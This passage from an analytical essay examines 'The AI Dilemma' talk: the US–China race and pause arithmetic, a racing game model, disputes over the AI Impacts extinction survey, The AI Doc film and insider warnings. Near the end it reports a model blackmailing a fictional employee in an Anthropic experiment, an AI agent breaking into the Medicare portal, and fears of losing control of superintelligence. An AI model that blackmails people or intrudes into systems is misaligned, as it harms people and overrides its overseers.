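Distillation fits the Center's claim best. A developer sends a strong model many questions, records its answers and trains another model to reproduce them. This is cheap because the owner of the strong model has already paid for the trial and error that produced good answers. Because distillation requires access to those answers, rivals can learn from every publicly released model but not from one that is held back. OpenAI looks for customers who are distilling its models, according to 日本時事新聞. Stolen weights would be worse. A paper on Harris and his colleagues' 2023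 reading list argues that modern weapons are too complex to imitate easily. That reasoning applies poorly to AI. An engineer who captures a fighter jet still has to work out how to build one, whereas a thief with a model's weights and enough chips can run it immediately.

Chinese companies also rent advanced chips in data centres abroad, which has little to do with how fast American companies release products. Sheehan told the podcast that US export controls, despite smuggling and loopholes, have left Chinese companies with less computing power than American ones. A shortage of chips can hold back even a company that is good at imitation.

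The Center's claim is therefore partly right. Fast release helps Chinese developers through distillation, but nobody has measured how much of their progress depends on it.

### How long a delay can America afford?

Amodei gives the best-known case against stopping. He thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because powerful AI has great benefits and authoritarian states must not build it first. Harris has described the fear behind this position fairly. On Your Undivided Attention, he imagined a hostile country using powerful AI to create an army of 100 million hackers, and granted that this risk alone could seem enough to justify racing.

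How much of its lead the United States would lose by pausing depends heavily on the length of the pause. Suppose it leads China by L months and all its companies stop for d months. If a share c of Chinese progress depends on new American work, China also slows, and the remaining lead is L − (1 − c) × d. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. With a six-month lead, a six-week stop would reduce it to four and a half months if China depends on nothing American, or to five months if a third of Chinese progress depends on American work. In the second case, a year-long stop would leave China two months ahead. The Center is right about haste if c is above zero, but a long pause would leave the American lead nearly unchanged only if c were close to one.

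A delay by Anthropic alone would barely set America back, because the company's American competitors would carry on. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China, such as tighter chip controls.

Lifland accepts the arithmetic but draws a different conclusion. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, longer than any American lead. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China". So the China objection is strong against a long pause by one country, weak against a delay of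 weeks, and irrelevant to a pause that both countries keep.

The US and Chinese governments have made a modest start on cooperation. In September 2026, when President Trump hosted a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline doesn't oblige either country to slow down.

### Is the race inevitable?

Harris argues that people who believe the race can't be stopped make that belief come true. In the 2025 conversation he laid out the reasoning he hears from AI executives. They think powerful AI is coming whatever they do, and that if they hold back, somebody else will build it, perhaps somebody with worse values. They conclude that they have a moral duty to get there first. But to win, they have to take the same shortcuts that made them distrust their rivals.

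A two-player game shows when he is right. Each player chooses to slow down or race without knowing the other's choice. In an ordinary rivalry, the best result for a player is to race while the other slows down. But if the danger is shared, because a reckless winner may lose control of what it builds, the best result is for both to slow down.

| Your payoff | The other slows | The other races |
|---|---|---|
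| Ordinary rivalry: you slow | 3 | 1 |
| Ordinary rivalry: you race | 4 | 2 |
| Shared danger: you slow | 4 | 1 |
| Shared danger: you race | 3 | 2 |

Under ordinary rivalry, racing is the better choice whatever you expect the other side to do. You get 4 instead of 3 if it slows down, and 2 instead of 1 if it races. Both sides therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have had 3 each if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Beliefs about the other side don't change the best choice, so Harris's argument fails here even if each side is certain that the other would slow down.

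With shared danger, your best choice depends on what you expect the other side to do. If it slows down, you do better by slowing too (4 against 3), but if it races, you do better by racing (2 against 1). If p is the probability you give to the other side slowing down, slowing is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so slowing is better when p is above one half. Two players who each think the other will probably race will therefore both race, and each will take the other's racing as proof that it was right, which is the self-fulfilling belief Harris describes.

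In October 2026 he told Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026) that the race changes when "the fear of all of us losing" outgrows "the fear of me losing to you". In the table, this is the shift from ordinary rivalry to shared danger. But the fear of losing to the other side remains, because slowing down alone still earns only 1. Both governments also have to see the danger. Transformer quotes the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and an official who thinks so still sees the race as ordinary rivalry.

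Verification would make it safer to trust the other side. If inspectors could catch cheating early enough for you to resume racing before you fell far behind, slowing alone might earn 1.8 instead of 1. Slowing down would then be the better choice if you thought the other side was more than about 17% likely to do the same. Inspectors would have to know where the large stocks of advanced chips are and whether anyone is using them for a forbidden training run. Xu thinks that intelligence agencies or Nvidia, the leading chip designer, would notice if China smuggled in enough chips for a crash programme. Better training methods would be much harder to detect, since a few researchers can work on them without a conspicuous building.

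American companies face the same problem with one another. Amodei wants to require every frontier company to give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, so that they can check its safety claims, and Anthropic has begun to do this voluntarily. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports collective action among the laboratories, together with government measures that change incentives (the numbers in the table) and make monitoring easier (which raises p). Amodei also hopes that competition can help. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, and that its example encourages others to do the same.

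## How were the talk and its defence received?

Critics wrote at length about "The AI Dilemma" but very little about the episode that defended it, which no major publication seems to have reviewed. The date of each criticism matters because Harris and Raskin could have responded in the episode only to what was published before 11 May 2023.

### The charge of panic

The technology journalist Steven Levy saw the New York presentation, which opened by comparing AI to nuclear weapons, and wrote about it for WIRED in March 2023 under the headline "How to Start an AI Panic". He agreed that companies should be thoughtful about how they release AI, but found it "hard to think clearly if it's presented as the apocalypse", as quoted in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*. The tone reminded Levy of *The Social Dilemma*, which he likened to *Reefer Madness*, a 1930s film about the horrors of marijuana.

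Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, went much further in the *Playbook* in April 2023. She called Harris's work "Panic-as-a-Business" because warning people about technology is his career and his income. This is a reason to check Harris's claims, as Andreessen's investments are a reason to check his.

Her review of the talk for Techdirt, also from April, has better arguments. She objects that Harris and Raskin treat social media as the proven cause of many harms, although the research is inconclusive and other causes are at work. This is a serious problem for the talk, because they ask their audience to fear the second contact with AI because of what happened in the first. She also thinks the name "Gollem" encourages people to imagine a creature with intentions. She points out that Google claimed one of its models had learned Bengali without being trained on it, when Bengali was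 in the training data. Harris and Raskin made a similar claim about Persian in the talk, and such a skill is less mysterious if the training text contained the language.

*The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023), published in the Daily Beast after the episode, argues that critics of social media were losing attention to people who warned of extinction, such as Yudkowsky, and hastily changed their message to compete. The chronology doesn't fit Harris. The essay places his presentation a month after the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, but he gave it before both the letter and Yudkowsky's widely read article in *Time*.

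The essay's argument that caution can do harm is stronger. It notes that nuclear technology also produces electricity without carbon emissions, and blames the campaign against it for higher emissions since. The Center's answer on benefits and harms doesn't address what people might lose by waiting.

### "Half of AI researchers"

The most specific dispute was over Harris's claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction from a failure to control AI. The number comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) by the research group AI Impacts. The group emailed about 4,271 people who had published at one of two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 (17%) replied. It asked some respondents how likely it was that a failure to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Of the 162 who answered,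 81 put the chance at 10% or higher.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, pointed out the figure of 81 in a fact-check that Weiss-Blatt cited in April. Two days before the episode, Sundin (2023) made a similar complaint in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* and put the question's response rate at 4%.

The small number of answers is less of a problem than it looks, because AI Impacts gave each respondent a random selection of questions to keep the survey short, and most of the 738 never saw this one. Sundin's 4% counts them as if they had declined to answer. A random sample of 162 that splits evenly has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so the true share among people willing to take the survey was probably between 42% and 58%.

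The researchers who never replied are a bigger problem, because nobody knows what they would have said. If only 20% of them would have answered 10% or more, the share among everyone invited would be about 25% (0.17 × 50% + 0.83 × 20%), not half. Some participants also dropped out before finishing. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's lead researcher, Katja Grace, replies that 95% of participants reached the end, but that figure is for 2023, and only 73% finished in 2022.

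Harris also changed the question by telling his audience that humans would "go extinct" and leaving out disempowerment. Grace concedes that it isn't clear how much of the probability people gave was for literal extinction, though she thinks there is some evidence that the share is low.

He had also picked the more alarming of two similar questions. AI Impacts asked a separate group of 149 people about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances by any route, and their median answer was 5%, while the median for the question about loss of control was 10%. That is illogical, since one route to a disaster can't be more likely than all the routes together. AI Impacts suggested that the difference might be due to chance, or to a more detailed story feeling more probable.

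In October 2023 AI Impacts repeated the survey with authors from six publication venues and got 2,778 responses. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a peer-reviewed paper from October 2025, report both rounds:

| What respondents gave a probability for | 2022: answers | 2022: gave 10% or more | 2023: answers | 2023: gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
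| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction | 559 | 48% | 2,704 | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 149 | Under half | 1,321 | 47% |
| The same, from a failure to control AI | 162 | 50% | 661 | 51% |
| The same as the second row, within 100 years | Not asked | Not asked | 655 | 41% |

The result that Harris used held up when four times as many people answered the question. The first row, which has by far the most answers, moved the other way.

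Objections to the survey continued in January 2024, when Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quoted Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who had read the questions and declined to take part. He complained that some of them told respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, and that almost any answer could then sound alarming. His complaint applies to the first row of the table. The extinction questions don't make that assumption, and the shares giving 10% or more were higher there in 2023.

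Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the survey but regretted it because it never specified how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face noted that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics, and suspected that busy senior researchers were less likely to reply. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to respondents' estimates of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, but they have no comparable finding for the ethics conferences.

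Several critics also suspect that the survey's funders, some of whom support work on extinction risk, biased the results, or that worried researchers were more likely to respond. Grace's best reply is that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of superhuman AI gave the same median risk as everyone else, 5%. This is good evidence for the median but weaker support for Harris's claim, which was about the share of people who put the risk at 10% or more.

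AI researchers are also not trained forecasters. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause extinction by 2100. AI experts in the same study gave 3%. Both figures are for literal extinction by a fixed date, so they should be lower than AI Impacts' numbers, but the gap between the two groups is large. Wording can matter even more. College graduates' estimates of the risk from AI fell by a factor of nearly a million when the study's researchers showed them the odds of rare events, such as death by lightning, before asking.

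The 2023 respondents gave Harris less support on other questions. About 68% thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one. When asked what pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic, 35% chose a slower pace and 39% a faster one, although Harris had proposed slowing deployment rather than progress. He could fairly have said that about half of the researchers who answered one version of the question put the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of human power at 10% or more.

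### What the episode left alone

Mitchell, Weiss-Blatt and Sundin had all published by 11 May, but none of the five answers in the show notes mentions the survey. The Center for Humane Technology recommended the *New York Times* essay as further reading, and that essay repeats the survey claim and the comparison to boarding a plane.

The journalist Kara Swisher, who had attended the presentation, challenged Harris on the number in an interview quoted by The Daily Beast. She told him that it came from about 150 responses to a survey that had not been peer reviewed. "Don't trust one survey," he replied. His answer was sensible, but hard to reconcile with putting the survey at the centre of a talk. To its credit, the Center carried an interview between Harris and Swisher on its own podcast in June 2023.

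The episode dealt better with the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from harms people already face. The fifth answer is almost entirely about ordinary uses of AI and the damage they do now, so a critic worried about bias or job losses might agree with much of it. Weiss-Blatt's list of neglected problems starts with deepfakes, and about 86% of the researchers in the 2023 survey thought that false information, including deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario listed. But the show notes don't address her doubts about the evidence against social media.

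### From the stage to Washington

The talk also had an influential and often sympathetic audience. More than a hundred people from government, media, business and philanthropy attended the New York presentation, and the Center took the later online response as a sign that leaders were ready for a difficult conversation.

On 30 May 2023, 19 days after the episode, Altman, Google DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 others signed a one-sentence statement. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement made it harder to dismiss the fear of extinction as an invention of outsiders, though critics could still say that the companies were advertising how powerful their products were.

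Harris met President Biden that summer to discuss regulating AI. In *Spotlight on AI*, a later episode of the podcast, he, Barcay and Raskin recommended his account of the meeting to listeners. Harris was also invited to the closed-door forum on AI that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held in September with Elon Musk, Bill Gates and other technology executives. He had been a prominent critic of technology companies for years, so the 27-minute episode probably didn't lead to either the meeting or the invitation.

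### The AI Doc

The talk's clearest later influence was on the film *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, which opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. In Center for Humane Technology's *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"*, the producer Ted Tremper recalls that his colleague Daniel Kwan got him interested in the subject by sending him "The AI Dilemma". Harris and Raskin appear in the film and hope it will do for AI what *The Day After* did for nuclear war, a comparison they had made on stage three years earlier.

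The film follows its co-director Daniel Roher, who is about to become a father. He hears how AI might lead to human extinction, then looks for hope among people excited about AI, and finally questions three heads of AI companies, who don't reassure him. The filmmakers interviewed more than 40 people on camera. Raskin thinks both optimists and pessimists will find their views well represented.

Weiss-Blatt disagreed. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (Techdirt, April 2026), she argues that giving extreme predictions so much time with so little challenge makes them look like established expertise. She objects in particular that the film places Harris in the sensible middle without telling viewers that the Center had received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, the organization behind the 2023 pause letter, partly for "messaging cohesion" among groups concerned with existential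 risk. Other reviewers also found Roher too gentle with his guests, including the enthusiasts.

Weiss-Blatt's other evidence is mixed. In an Anthropic experiment, a model blackmailed a fictional employee. She is right that the film makes this sound spontaneous, when researchers had worked through hundreds of prompts to produce it. But OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal two months after her review, and nobody had staged that. She also cites Harris's 2023 remark to the broadcaster Glenn Beck that he wouldn't have accepted an AI cure for his late mother's cancer if the world went extinct a year later. She takes this as opposition to using AI against cancer. However, hardly anyone would accept that trade, and people disagree about whether AI offers it. She closes by warning that China is racing ahead while Western filmmakers make films about doom, which is very close to the third myth.

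### Warnings from inside the companies

In September 2026 the extinction argument reached a far larger audience than the talk had. Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Amodei had told Axios a year earlier that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

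Many people saw Hubinger's post as fear marketing because Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public. Weiss-Blatt had accused Altman of the same thing in 2023. A resignation is harder to explain as fear marketing.

These warnings come from a few prominent people, so they can't show what half of AI researchers believe. But they weaken an objection to Harris's comparison with a plane. Sundin had argued in 2023 that there was no plane yet, and that asking AI researchers about superintelligence was like asking the Wright brothers about the safety of a jumbo jet. Superintelligence still doesn't exist, but Hubinger works at a company that is trying to build it, on the team meant to make it safe, so he is much more like Harris's worried engineer than a conference author answering a survey is. Axios used nearly the same image when it asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety giving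 passengers one-in-ten odds of catastrophe.

Paul Christiano, whose concern Raskin had misattributed in 2023, joined OpenAI's board the same month. He wrote that he expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment, and that most people could then die.
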